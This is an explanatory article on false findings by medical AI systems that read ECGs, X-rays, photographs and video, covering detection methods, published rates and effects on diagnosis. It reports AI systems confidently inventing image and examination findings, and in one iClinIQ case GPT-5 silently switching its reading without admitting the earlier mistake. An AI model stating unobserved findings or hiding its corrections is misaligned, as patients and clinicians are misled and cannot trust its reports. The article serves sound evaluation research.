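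A model can recognise the type of scan and still misread what it shows. AuntMinnieEurope's *Doubts cast on clinical readiness of ChatGPT-5* gives results for GPT-4V, an early multimodal model from OpenAI, on 230 CT, ultrasound and X-ray examinations. GPT-4V identified the type of scan every time and the part of the body 87.1% of the time, but it identified the disease correctly only 35.2% of the time. Its hallucination rate was 46.8%. A reader could easily overestimate such a model because it starts by correctly naming the type of scan and the organ, which makes the rest sound informed.

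Weak perception alone does not produce a false finding, because a model that cannot make out an ECG curve could say so, as a doctor can. But AMIE's instructions call for a detailed description of every ECG, and a model with this task may fill in what it cannot read with what the text makes likely. The causes probably combine most often in this way, with the description relying more on the patient's story when the image is harder to read.

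### How an early error spreads through a conversation

A false finding in a single question-and-answer exchange can do harm only once, but in a dialogue it becomes part of the input for every later turn. In AMIE, Saab and colleagues divide a consultation into history taking, diagnosis and management, and follow-up questions. During history taking, AMIE keeps a condensed patient profile and a provisional differential diagnosis and updates both from the conversation, so a false finding can carry over into either one.

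Suppose AMIE writes early on that an ECG may show atrial fibrillation when the rhythm is regular. The statement stays in the conversation and can enter the profile, possibly without the word "may". AMIE then ranks atrial fibrillation higher in the differential diagnosis and asks about palpitations and stroke risk. The patient, who now believes that something is wrong with the rhythm, may remember a flutter last month, which looks like independent support. When AMIE presents its diagnosis, its instructions require it to cite findings from the artifacts, so it cites the false finding as evidence. The false finding also affects the management plan and the form that AMIE completes at the end.

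AMIE has chances to recover from an error. The image remains in the conversation, and before presenting a diagnosis AMIE asks questions meant to support or refute each possibility. These steps can bring out contrary evidence, though they may not correct the error.

A false statement from an earlier turn reaches the model in the same way as a false detail in a prompt, so the planted-detail experiment is a rough guide to the risk. If models accept fabricated details in someone else's case description at least half the time, they may well accept their own earlier false statements. The comparison is loose because a model might treat its own words as more or less reliable than someone else's.

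Even one distracting sentence in a prompt can affect a model's answers. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 34 models text-based radiology questions, along with a clinician's explanation that supported the correct answer. Adding one distracting or partly conflicting sentence lowered accuracy only from 94.1% to 92.5%, but high-risk errors, meaning wrong answers that could plausibly lead to significant harm or delay, rose from 2.6% to 3.5%. The models also made those errors slightly more consistently when asked the same question again. The prompt still contained the correct explanation, which is more help than a model usually has after misreading an ECG.

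*When Fluency Masks Failure*, by the telehealth company iCliniq, describes a test in which GPT-5 made an error but did not persist in it. A patient reported tooth pain on one side and uploaded a dental X-ray, and GPT-5 identified an infection on the opposite side. A few turns later, it switched to the correct side and changed its explanation to match, without acknowledging the mistake. The patient could have been left with two incompatible readings and no sign of which to trust. This is one case that a company chose to publish, so it cannot show how often models persist in such errors or silently correct them.

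### Newer and larger models

Newer models make fewer errors on some tests and more on others. ICT&health's *How well does OpenAI’s GPT-5 answer health questions?* reports that hallucinations on general medical questions fell from 15.8% of responses with GPT-4o to 1.6% with GPT-5 when GPT-5 used extra reasoning time. OpenAI made this comparison on its own test of health conversations.

The planted-detail test gave the opposite result. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the fabricated detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. With a cautionary prompt, GPT-5's rate fell to 7.67%, compared with 23% for GPT-4o with a caution in the earlier study. GPT-5 seems better at detecting a fabricated detail but no more likely to check for one without the caution. A developer who tested the models only with the caution, or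 only without it, would draw the wrong conclusion about which is safer.

Results for missing images are also mixed. Asadi and colleagues found that the newest version of a model sometimes had a higher mirage rate than its predecessors, but their test scores also show progress in the use of images. On a test of 2,000 expert-level medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 49.2% correctly without the images and 65.9% with them, a gain of about 17 percentage points. The newer Gemini 3 Pro answered 37.9% correctly without the images and 77.8% with them, a gain of about 40 points. On a test of microscope images, the gain was about 19 points for the older model and 37 for the newer one. Gemini 3 Pro therefore depended more on the images, or at least did worse without them, which is desirable. The multimodal AMIE study used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is older than both models.

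The effect of size is harder to assess than the effect of age. The 34 models in the study by Wind and colleagues ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. They also differed in design, training data and developer, so the comparison cannot establish whether making a model larger causes more or fewer confident errors. The conditions of use, meaning what the models were given to work with, accounted for 45% of the variation in high-risk errors, and the model family accounted for 8%.

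The clearest case in this study of accuracy improving while safety worsened came when the researchers replaced a single search of a radiology reference site with a report from a multi-step search. Average accuracy rose from 76.0% to 78.1%, and the share of answers that contradicted the clinician's explanation fell from 11.7% to 9.0%. But the share of answers that were wrong, clinically risky and highly consistent across repeated runs rose from 5.7% to 8.0%, the same rate as with no search.

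Higher accuracy did not make the remaining errors easier to spot. Across models and conditions, each additional percentage point of accuracy went with 0.4 points more consistency in the wrong answers. Models also shared errors. All 34 got one question wrong, and 33 chose an answer that a radiologist had labelled high-risk. Asking the same model again, or asking another, would have caught few of these mistakes. Wind and colleagues used only text and multiple-choice answers, and leave open whether the same holds when a model has to read an image.

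## How do specialists detect a false finding?

Specialists in the AMIE study compared what each doctor wrote about an image with the image itself. For the chest pain case, a cardiologist sees a split screen, with the transcript and the scenario, including the intended diagnosis, on the left and the questions on the right. The cardiologist opens the ECG in a new browser tab by clicking a link in the transcript.

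AMIE made eight statements about this ECG for the cardiologist to compare with the tracing. The cardiologist then answers questions from the Multimodal Understanding and Handling (MUH) rubric, which Saab and colleagues wrote to assess how doctors deal with artifacts. Two of the questions concern hallucination. The first, "did the doctor report something about the artifact that is not present?", covers the form that the doctor completes after the chat. The second, "hallucination of an artifact finding in the consultation", covers the chat itself. Both have the same three possible answers: no; yes, but clinically insignificant; and yes, clinically significant.

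Each answer applies to the whole chat or form, so a doctor who gets one of eight statements wrong receives the same "yes" as one who gets five wrong. The results therefore show how many consultations had at least one false finding, not how many false findings there were in total.

Several other MUH questions allow the answer "cannot rate / does not apply", but the hallucination items do not. A cardiologist who can't decide whether the T waves are enlarged still has to choose yes or no. A doctor who never describes the image in the chat can only receive a "no".

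### Different answers for the chat and the form

The two items can differ because the chat and the form contain different statements. A PCP may not mention an ECG to the patient but then write "ST elevation in two leads" in the form. If the elevation isn't there, only the form contains a false finding. AMIE generates its form from the conversation and its own notes, so it can also introduce an error in the form that the patient never saw.

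A false finding can also appear in the chat but not in the form. The form is for the most important image findings, so a doctor may wrongly report a slightly fast heart rate in the chat but leave it out of the form. Even when the same false statement appears in both, a specialist could reasonably grade the two differently, because a patient who reads that an ECG shows an old heart attack may panic, while a clinician who reads it in the form may check the tracing first.

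The form gives the fairer comparison between AMIE and the PCPs because both had to describe the image on it. But Saab and colleagues used the chat item to test whether hallucinations were associated with wrong diagnoses.

### Combining three specialists' ratings

Because the three specialists who rated a consultation could disagree, Saab and colleagues compared AMIE with the PCPs by majority vote. Each specialist rated both consultations for a scenario, which showed whether that specialist preferred AMIE, preferred the PCP or rated them equally. The scenario counted as a tie if at least two specialists rated AMIE and the PCP equally or if opinions divided evenly.

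This rule can hide a false finding that only one specialist notices. Suppose one cardiologist notices that AMIE has invented an abnormal rhythm, and the other two notice nothing wrong in either consultation. The result is a tie.

Saab and colleagues do not state how they combined the three ratings for the analysis of diagnostic accuracy. The choice could matter a great deal. In the invented example below, each specialist flags 10% of consultations without a false finding and 60% of those with one, and their errors are independent.

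| Rule for counting a consultation as hallucinated | Share of clean consultations flagged | Share of real false findings caught |
|---|---|---|
| At least one specialist flags it | 27.1% | 93.6% |
| At least two specialists flag it | 2.8% | 64.8% |
| All three specialists flag it | 0.1% | 21.6% |

Many of the consultations classed as "hallucinated" under the first rule would contain no false findings, and the last rule would leave most false findings in the comparison group.

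Data on how often the specialists agreed would help a reader judge this, but Saab and colleagues give no agreement figure for either hallucination item. A simple percentage would not be enough. If two specialists each flagged a random 10% of consultations, they would still agree on 82% of them, mostly because both would usually answer "no". Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

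kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two specialists agreed on 90% of consultations, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. This is well below the maximum of 1, although 90% agreement sounds high.

### What could bias a specialist

Knowing the correct diagnosis is probably the most serious source of bias. A cardiologist who knows that the chest pain case is costochondritis has a reason to doubt the PCP's report of enlarged T waves. If the answer had been a heart attack, the cardiologist might have accepted the same description of the curve.

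This bias could make false findings look more harmful than they are. If specialists search harder for misreadings when the diagnosis is wrong, they will find more of them in those consultations, including some that are matters of opinion. Recorded hallucinations and wrong diagnoses would then occur together even if neither caused the other. Saab and colleagues could have reduced the problem by asking specialists to list the findings in each image before showing them the scenario or the transcript.

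Ambiguous images make the bias worse, because prior knowledge has the most influence when an image can be read in more than one way. For example, a specialist has to judge whether a T wave is tall enough to call enlarged, or whether a patch of skin is scaly. The problem is smallest for laboratory reports, because a haemoglobin value is either on the page or not, whatever the diagnosis.

Seeing both consultations for a scenario also affects the rating. If AMIE describes normal T waves and the PCP describes enlarged ones, the cardiologist knows to check the T waves, which should make the error easier to detect. But there is no contradiction to notice when AMIE and the PCP make the same error, or when only one of them mentions the feature.

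If specialists recognised AMIE by its style, their ratings on the hallucination items could shift in either direction. A specialist who distrusts AI might check AMIE's statements more carefully than a physician's, while one impressed by its fluent, orderly descriptions might check them less carefully.

### The "basilar ganglia" error

Experts can also overlook an error. In May 2024, Google introduced Med-Gemini, a family of medical AI models, in a research paper and a blog post. One example was meant to show the model catching something on a head CT scan that radiologists had missed. Med-Gemini reported an "old left basilar ganglia infarct". An infarct is an area of tissue that has died for lack of blood. The brain has no basilar ganglia. The model had merged the basal ganglia, a brain region that helps control movement, with the basilar artery, which supplies the brainstem.

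The paper's more than 50 authors and the medical professionals who reviewed it before publication all missed the error, according to The Verge's *Google's healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025). Bryan Moore, a neurologist, noticed it and told Google, which changed "basilar" to "basal" in the blog post without announcing the correction. After Moore criticised this publicly, Google restored the original wording and added a caption explaining that the model had learned a common transcription mistake from its training data. The paper still contained the error when The Verge published its report in August 2025.

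Google maintains that the model found a real abnormality and used the wrong word for it. Michael Pencina, chief data scientist at Duke Health, told The Verge that a hallucination was much more likely than a typo. If Google is right about the scan, the model misnamed the location of a real infarct, which is a less serious error than inventing a stroke. The error could still mislead, because doctors usually treat problems in the two places very differently.

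The case is troubling because a reader with medical training could have caught the error from the words alone, without seeing the scan, whereas nobody can catch a misread T wave without opening the ECG. However, the AMIE specialists should have caught more errors, because they were asked directly whether each statement was true, and the authors and reviewers were not.

Researchers could measure how well specialists detect false findings by planting false statements in some of the transcripts and counting how many the specialists flag, much as the *RadMatch* researchers planted errors in radiology reports. Saab and colleagues describe no such test. Without one, a "no" from a specialist could mean that the description was correct or that the specialist missed an error.

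Maulin Shah, chief medical information officer at the US hospital system Providence, told The Verge that he does not trust human reviewers to catch these errors at every level. He hopes for software that uses one AI model to check another's output as it appears and hide or flag the doubtful parts. Jonathan Chen of Stanford's medical school cautioned that using AI to check AI is also imperfect.

### The AMIE auto-rater

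During development, Saab and colleagues used an auto-rater that scores a simulated consultation 1 if it contains a hallucination and 0 if it does not. The auto-rater costs far less than a panel of specialists and can score thousands of conversations, so the developers could test each change to the system quickly.

The auto-rater runs on Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same model as AMIE. If that model tends to report ST elevation where there is none, the auto-rater may repeat AMIE's mistake when grading it. The auto-rater is also given the patient's true condition, as the specialists were, which could bias its ratings in a similar way.

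Saab and colleagues tested whether the auto-rater's scores could be trusted by comparing them with specialists' ratings. They picked two specialists at random for each consultation and called one the anchor. They then measured how well the auto-rater and the second specialist each agreed with the anchor about which consultations were better or worse. The auto-rater agreed with the anchor about as well as the second specialist did, and significantly better than chance.

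The specialists' ratings came from the text-only study of 159 scenarios, first described in the preprint *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu et al., 2024). Patients in that study shared no images, so there were none to misdescribe. The comparison is therefore evidence that the auto-rater can notice an invented symptom or medicine, but not that it can notice an invented finding on an ECG.

If two specialists often disagree about what counts as a hallucination, an auto-rater can match a second specialist's performance and still often be wrong. The comparison also concerned ranking, so an auto-rater could put consultations in roughly the right order while flagging far too few of them. Saab and colleagues caution that automated scores may not be directly comparable to human ratings. The auto-rater is therefore better suited to comparing two versions of AMIE than to measuring how often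 either one hallucinates.

### Checking claims against a reference report

Automatic detection is easier in radiology, because large collections of chest X-rays come with reports by radiologists. A program can split a computer-written report into claims and look for each one in the radiologist's report. GREEN, an evaluation method described in *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), sorts errors into categories similar to those of *FineRadScore*.

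*HalluCXR* (2026), a study of six multimodal models that read chest X-rays, uses an automatic search for disease names that takes negation into account. Radiologists spend much of a report ruling things out, and a simple search would count "no pneumonia" as a finding of pneumonia. A language model then cross-checks the search results. The procedure separates invented findings from omissions.

Compared with 250 annotations by human experts, the method reached an F1 score of 0.959 and a kappa of 0.870. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged cases that really are errors, with recall, the share of real errors that the method flags. A high F1 can be misleading when errors are common. If 80 of 100 reports contained a hallucination, a program that flagged all 100 would have a precision of 80%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.89, even though it could not tell which reports contained one. Its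 kappa would be zero. The method's kappa of 0.870 is therefore more convincing than its F1, and suggests that software can come close to expert judgement on this task.

Specialists' reference reports are useful for testing a model before release, but a check during a live consultation has to work from the image or from the model's own behaviour. A patient who photographs a rash on a phone, for example, has no dermatologist's report to compare with the model's description.

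### Comparing repeated answers

One check is to ask the model the same question several times. If it reports atrial fibrillation in five of ten answers and a regular rhythm in the other five, at least five are wrong, and the software can warn the user even if it can't identify which ones.

The semantic entropy method of Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues turns this idea into a number. It first groups answers that mean the same thing, so that "AF" and "atrial fibrillation" count as one answer. It then calculates the entropy, or spread, of the groups:

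H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of answers in each group. Ten identical answers give an entropy of 0. An even split between two answers gives 0.69 with natural logarithms, the highest value for two groups.

Rewording a question can also expose unstable answers. Judy Gichoya, a radiologist at Emory University, tested MedGemma, a newer Google medical model, on an X-ray showing gas under the diaphragm. MedGemma answered correctly the first time but hallucinated several diagnoses when she reworded the question slightly. On a rib X-ray, it found the problem when the question included the patient's age and gender, but called the chest normal when those details were left out. A program that compared the answers would have detected a conflict in both cases. However, Gichoya described only these two examples to The Verge, and they don't show what share of false findings the method would catch.

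The main weakness of measuring entropy is that it misses errors the model repeats every time, because ten identical answers have an entropy of 0 even if they are wrong. Such errors may be common when the patient's story strongly suggests a finding, since the story is the same on each attempt.

*Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* raises the further objection that a consistency score for a whole response gives little information about which phrases the image supports. If AMIE described an ECG several times and only its remark about the T waves changed, a doctor would want a warning about that remark, not the entire message.

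### Linking each claim to part of the image

A more direct approach is to check where in the image a finding is. In *Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports*, Mahmood, Machado-Reyes and colleagues (2025) trained a model to check both the findings in a computer-written report and their stated locations. Its scores had a concordance correlation coefficient of 0.997 with scores from a check against the correct answers. This coefficient reaches 1 only if the two sets of scores are identical, whereas an ordinary correlation can be perfect even when one score is always twice the other.

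The fact-checking model can apparently score reports without the correct answers almost as well as another method can with them. However, the scores can match almost perfectly even when the model flags the wrong sentences. For example, if a report contains two errors and the model flags one of them plus one correct statement, its error count is right but it has misclassified two sentences.

Pointing to a region also doesn't prove that the model used it. *Hallucination Detection and Correction in Medical VLMs via Counter-Evidence Verification* (2026) describes a method called CoEV that tests whether it did. Suppose a model reports fluid at the base of the left lung. CoEV locates that part of the X-ray, masks it and checks whether the claim changes. If the model still reports the fluid, the claim evidently came from somewhere else, such as the patient's history.

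CoEV counts a claim as grounded only if it is both correct and sensitive to the masking. This is stricter than the AMIE specialists' definition, as the four possible outcomes show.

| The claim about fluid is | Hiding the region changes the claim | CoEV | AMIE specialists' definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | Grounded | No hallucination |
| Correct | No | Hallucination | No hallucination |
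| Wrong | Yes | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| Wrong | No | Hallucination | Hallucination |

The second row is the lucky guess. It does this patient no harm, and a specialist comparing the report with the image would have no reason to object. But it is a useful warning for a developer, because a model that guesses from the history will be wrong about the next patient whose X-ray doesn't match their history.

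Masking should work well for findings that occupy one place, such as a mole or a patch of fluid. It works less well for some ECG findings. The irregular rhythm of atrial fibrillation runs through the whole tracing, so a model that read it correctly might give the same answer with a few heartbeats hidden. Masking is also hard to apply to statements that something is absent, such as "no fracture", because they don't refer to a particular spot.

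### Acting on a detected error

Some researchers use detection to correct the report. *CheXPoT* (2026) checks the findings in a finished chest X-ray report against evidence from the image, removes unsupported claims and rewrites the rest. It works on reports from existing models without retraining them. *Process Reward Models for Sentence-Level Verification of LVLM Radiology Reports* (2025) trains a small separate model to judge each sentence in the context of the report. Hospital software could use the model's scores to reject doubtful reports or to pick the best of several generated reports.

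The small model detected hallucinated sentences better than methods that rely on the report-writing model's word probabilities or internal activity. It also still separated good sentences from bad ones when a different model wrote the reports. This is useful in practice because companies often don't let outsiders access a model's internals, and they replace their models frequently.

Automatically removing suspect sentences is riskier than flagging them for a radiologist. If 20 of 1,000 sentences are false, a checker that catches 95% of false sentences and wrongly flags 5% of true ones would remove 19 false sentences and 49 true ones. Some of those true sentences might describe a tumour or a fracture. If the checker only flagged the 68 sentences, a radiologist could compare them with the images and keep the true ones.

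## How often do false findings occur?

Published rates of false findings range from 0% to well over half, mainly because researchers count different things. The highest rates come from tests built to provoke errors, such as questions about missing images. Ordinary consultations and records give much lower rates, but even these are hard to compare because some researchers count consultations with at least one false finding and others count sentences. Studies also use different judges, such as a specialist with the image open, a physician watching a live chat or another language model.

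### Consultations with photographs, ECGs and documents

AMIE and the PCPs each completed 105 consultations, and Saab and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between them in specialist-rated hallucination for skin photographs, ECGs or clinical documents (p > 0.05). The preprint's text describes this result as "no increase" in hallucination but gives no percentages.

That description is stronger than the test supports. Saab and colleagues compared the ratings for each type of artifact with McNemar's test, which uses only the scenarios where AMIE and the PCP got different results. Suppose one type has 35 scenarios, a third of the total. In nine, only the PCP makes a false finding, in three only AMIE does, and in the rest neither does. The PCPs' rate is 26% and AMIE's is 9%, yet the p-value is about 0.15. It would be the same if the numbers were reversed and AMIE made three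 times as many false findings as the PCPs. Saab and colleagues also adjusted their p-values for the number of comparisons, which makes a real difference even harder to detect.

The specialists rated AMIE significantly higher on how accurately it identified the important findings, for all three types of artifact (p < 0.001). Since that score also counts omissions, and the ratings for false findings alone did not differ significantly, AMIE's advantage may have come mostly from omitting less. This reading is tentative because a five-point accuracy score can detect smaller differences than a question about whether any false finding occurred.

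These results compare AMIE with the PCPs within each type of artifact, so they cannot show which type produces the most false findings. ECGs are the most likely candidate for AMIE. When Saab and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on isolated artifacts, they judged it robust on skin photographs and documents but only sufficient as a baseline on ECGs. The auto-rater flagged 4% or less of AMIE's simulated consultations, including 1% of those with ECGs, but its scores are weak evidence about misread images.

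### Real patients in a primary care clinic

AMIE's first consultations with real patients were text chats without images, so they can show whether it misstates what a patient has said, but not how often it misreads an ECG. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, 100 patients of a primary care practice in Boston chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched each chat live through screen sharing and could stop it for any of four reasons, including potential clinical harm. Afterwards the physician spoke with the patient and was instructed to correct any errors or hallucinations.

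No supervisor stopped a chat. On three occasions, a supervisor made a remark to the patient:

- One clarified the patient's symptoms to rule out an emergency, which the patient did not have.
- One clarified when the patient should seek emergency care.
- One corrected AMIE for saying that the date of the patient's surgery was in the future, when it had already passed.

Only the last remark corrected a false statement. AMIE got a detail wrong about a real surgery rather than inventing the surgery. The error may have occurred because the model lacked the current date. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model behind AMIE at the start of the study, had a knowledge cutoff of January 2025, and the study ran from April to November of that year. The model could therefore have treated an operation in March 2025 as a future event.

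One false statement in 100 chats is a rate of 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about 5%. The true rate is probably higher, because an error was counted only if a supervisor noticed and mentioned it. AMIE also summarised its understanding for the patient and invited corrections before giving its assessment, so a patient could fix a false detail without the supervisor remarking on it.

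The rate also combines results from two models. After 50 chats, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because the responses had become too slow.

Two other groups of physicians had a chance to notice false statements. One, a panel of internists, rated the transcripts for the 98 patients who went on to see a clinician. The internists were not asked about hallucinations, but they did rate how accurately AMIE had explained clinical information. The rating was very favourable in 93 cases and favourable in two, and the question did not apply in the other three. However, each rating was the median of three internists' scores, so it could still be very favourable if only one of them spotted an error.

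The clinicians who saw the patients could compare AMIE's account with what the patient told them. Clinicians who had read the transcript or summary completed 44 surveys, expressing trust in AMIE's information in 64% of them and distrust in only one. This is mildly reassuring, but a clinician can trust an account that contains an unnoticed error, and more than half of the visits had no such survey.

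The researchers also excluded people with known pregnancies, mental health complaints or a need for emergency care, and every patient knew that a physician was watching. The rate might differ among patients who are more seriously ill or who test the system with doubtful claims from the internet.

### Video consultations

Video gives an AI system more to misperceive, such as a movement, a facial expression or where a patient points. It also makes a different kind of false finding possible, in which the system reports the result of a physical examination that never took place.

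Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice*, observed false findings in AI co-clinician, another Google system that talks with patients by video. Ten resident physicians played the patients in 20 scenarios. The system completed 30 consultations, as did PCPs and each of two comparison systems. In recordings of AI co-clinician, the researchers found that it sometimes confidently reported examination findings that nobody had elicited or observed, including sounds that a doctor normally hears through a stethoscope.

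In a pancreatitis case, the system inferred rebound tenderness, which is pain when an examiner presses on the abdomen and then lets go, without asking the questions needed to confirm it. It also misread the actor's gesture, placing the pain in the upper abdomen when the actor had pointed to the navel. This false finding about location affected the system's later questions.

Shah and colleagues call the invented examination results "contextual completion", because the system seems to fill in results that fit the course of the case. They consider this a new safety risk specific to telemedicine. The setting may be new, but the error closely resembles a model describing an X-ray it never received. The researchers say only that these errors happen "sometimes", without giving a rate, and they don't report a comparable count for the PCPs.

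AI co-clinician scored 51% on physical examination, and the PCPs scored 73%. This gap does not measure the difference in false findings, because the system also lost points for skipping feasible examinations and giving vague instructions.

#### AMIE's video tests

The researchers behind *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* tested AMIE's perception of particular signs with short audio and video clips. An auto-rater compared each response with a description of the correct one and gave it a score from 0 to 1. The average scores varied greatly:

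| What AMIE had to recognise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Behaviour that indicates pain | 88% |
| Skin signs | 75% |
| Signs in muscles and joints | 70% |
| Mood and emotional expression | 29% |
| Tremor | 24% |
| Nystagmus (rapid, involuntary eye movements) | 3% |

AMIE scored 3% for nystagmus, but its failures in the other 97% of clips were not necessarily false findings. In one type of test, a patient raises the right hand and asks what they are showing. If AMIE answers "your left hand", it makes a false finding. If it says that it cannot see the hand clearly, it fails to give the required answer but makes no false finding. In the nystagmus clips, AMIE may have failed to mention the eye movements, which would be an omission.

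The low scores show where false findings are most likely if the system has to give an answer. Tremor and nystagmus involve small, fast movements, and a model that cannot detect them may rely on what the patient says instead. AMIE's design might also preserve such an error, because a component called the Perception Agent keeps a running list of visual and audio observations. A sign wrongly added to that list would remain available later in the call, just as a cough from the start of the call would.

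In the full study, ten PCPs held video consultations for the same 100 scenarios as AMIE, and 20 other PCPs judged the results. AMIE earned 74% of the points for perception and examination, compared with 47% for the doctors. The judges still noted that AMIE missed visual cues and left actors' mistakes uncorrected. In one consultation, the actor demonstrated movements of the left knee instead of the right, and AMIE did not notice. If AMIE then described the right knee as moving normally, the missed cue would lead to a false finding.

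These results do not establish that AMIE perceives patients better than AI co-clinician, even though AMIE outscored the doctors in this study and AI co-clinician scored below them in the earlier one. The two studies used different scenarios, scoring and physicians. They also used different judges, with the actors rating performance in the study by Shah and colleagues and independent physicians rating it in the AMIE study.

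### Summaries and other records

The most precise rates come from written records, because a reader can check each sentence against its source. Asgari and colleagues tried 18 combinations of prompts and processing steps for turning consultation transcripts into notes. Clinicians checked 12,999 sentences in 450 notes and marked 191 (1.47%) as hallucinated. They also judged that the notes left out 1,712 of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts (3.45%).

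The two percentages can't be added to give an error rate of about 5%, because one is a share of note sentences and the other is a share of transcript sentences. The counts are easier to compare. The clinicians graded 84 hallucinations and 286 omissions as major. Omissions were less likely to be major, but there were so many of them that they accounted for over three times as many major errors. A hospital that looked only at the hallucination rate would miss most of the major errors in these notes.

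The clinic study of AMIE contains another small test of how a model handles medical text. To hide whether a diagnosis list or management plan came from AMIE or a clinician, the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite it in a standard format without adding or removing anything. Raters then compared 30 rewritten AMIE outputs and 30 rewritten clinician outputs with the originals. They found a clinically significant addition in one rewrite and clinically significant changes to existing information in two, all in rewrites of AMIE's outputs.

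One addition in 60 documents is a rate of 1.7%, which is not directly comparable to the 1.47% for consultation notes. The 1.7% is a share of whole documents and includes only clinically significant additions, while the 1.47% is a share of sentences and includes minor errors. The required format may also have encouraged additions. Every section of a management plan had to contain exactly two steps, so a model given a plan with only one follow-up step might make up another to fit the format.

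### Rates per sentence and rates per consultation

A low rate per sentence can produce a high rate per document. If each sentence has a probability p of containing a false finding, and errors in different sentences are independent, the probability that a document of n sentences contains at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of sentences contain an error, the chance that a 50-sentence summary contains at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. The chance is about 10% for a 10-sentence summary and 87% for a 200-sentence record. A company could accurately advertise that 99% of its system's sentences are free of hallucinations while more than a third of its 50-sentence summaries contain at least one.

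Real errors may not be independent. If a model misidentifies a patient's medicine, it may repeat the mistake in the history, the assessment and the plan. At an error rate of 1% per sentence, 100 summaries of 50 sentences each contain 50 false sentences on average. The same rate could mean 50 affected summaries with one false sentence each, or ten with five each.

Asgari and colleagues checked 450 notes, averaging about 29 sentences each, and found 191 hallucinated sentences. At most 42% of the notes could therefore have contained a hallucination. If errors were independent and equally likely in every sentence, about 35% of the notes would have contained one. For major hallucinations, the maximum is 19% and the estimate under the same assumptions is 17%. The true shares may be lower, since some of the 18 combinations probably produced more errors than others, concentrating them in fewer notes.

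The same arithmetic affects the comparison between AMIE and the PCPs. AMIE made eight statements about the ECG in the chest pain case. If each had a 2% chance of being false, the chance of at least one false finding would be 15%. A doctor who made two statements with the same error rate would have a 4% chance. If AMIE and the doctors really had similar rates per consultation, AMIE may therefore have been more reliable per statement. The rate per consultation matters more for a patient, though, because a single false statement can change the diagnosis.

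The table lists the main results with their units. "Score" marks a performance measure that cannot be converted into a rate of false findings.

| Source | What the researchers counted | Out of | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saab and colleagues | Findings not present in the artifact | 105 consultations each for AMIE and PCPs | Three specialists per consultation | No significant difference for any artifact type |
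| *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* | False statements corrected by a supervisor | 100 text chats | One supervising physician per chat | 1 (1%) |
| *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* | Clinically significant additions in rewriting | 60 documents | Human raters | 1 (1.7%) |
| Shah and colleagues | Examination results that nobody observed | Recorded video consultations | Research team | "Sometimes" |
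| *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* | Correct responses to audio and video clips | Clips for each kind of sign | Auto-rater | Score: 3% (nystagmus) to 88% (pain behaviour) |
| Asgari and colleagues | Hallucinated sentences | 12,999 note sentences | Clinicians | 1.47% |
| Asgari and colleagues | Omitted sentences | 49,590 transcript sentences | Clinicians | 3.45% |

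## How much do false findings lower diagnostic accuracy?

In the AMIE study, both AMIE and the PCPs listed the correct condition among their first three diagnoses less often when a specialist had noted a false finding in the chat. Saab and colleagues report that the drop in accuracy was significantly larger for the PCPs. They plot the accuracies with 95% confidence intervals, but the text doesn't give the percentages or the number of consultations in each group.

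The result shows that false findings and wrong diagnoses tend to occur together, but not how many of the wrong diagnoses would have been right if the doctor had described the image correctly. That number could be much smaller than the gap in the chart, or even zero.

### Image quality and use of the image

Saab and colleagues made two other comparisons of the same kind. For one, specialists rated whether each artifact was good enough to support a clinical decision. For the other, the specialists judged whether the doctor had used the artifact appropriately to guide the conversation and support the reasoning.

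| Specialists' judgement | Top-3 accuracy | AMIE compared with the PCPs |
|---|---|---|
| Low image quality | Lower for both | Significantly smaller loss |
| Appropriate use of the artifact | Higher for both | Similar gain |
| False finding in the chat | Lower for both | Significantly smaller loss |

Saab and colleagues take these results as a sign that the scenarios worked as intended. If accuracy had been the same with good and bad images, the patient's story alone might have been enough for a diagnosis. This argument is fair for image quality, which a specialist can judge without considering the doctor's conclusion, but weaker for appropriate use. The specialists knew the intended diagnosis, and few would say that a doctor had used an ECG "appropriately" to support the wrong one, so the question itself creates part of the association.

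Saab and colleagues also conclude that AMIE was more accurate because of how it used the images. Since appropriate use of the images brought a similar gain in accuracy for AMIE and the PCPs, it can explain the difference between them only if AMIE used the images appropriately more often. For example, if appropriate use adds 20 points to accuracy, and occurs in 90% of AMIE's consultations and 60% of the PCPs', AMIE gains 18 points overall and the PCPs gain 12. The specialists rated AMIE's reasoning about artifacts more highly than the PCPs' in all three specialties, so the conclusion may well be right.

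### Losses that top-3 accuracy can hide

Top-3 accuracy is the same whether the correct condition is ranked first, second or third. A false finding can therefore move the correct condition from first place to third without changing the score, as in this invented example with 100 consultations in each group.

| Place of the correct condition | Without a false finding | With a false finding |
|---|---|---|
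| First | 70 | 45 |
| Second | 10 | 25 |
| Third | 5 | 15 |
| Lower or missing | 15 | 15 |

Top-3 accuracy is 85% in both groups, but top-1 accuracy falls from 70% to 45%. This matters to patients because the first diagnosis often determines what happens next. In the chest pain case, the PCP put heart attack first and costochondritis fourth, which counts as a miss for top-3 accuracy. If costochondritis had been third, the consultation would have counted as correct, and the patient might still have gone to the emergency department.

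Top-3 accuracy can also exaggerate a loss, because moving the correct condition from third place to fourth counts as much as leaving it out. Saab and colleagues report accuracy at every list length from one to ten for all consultations combined, but only top-3 accuracy when they separate consultations with a false finding from those without one.

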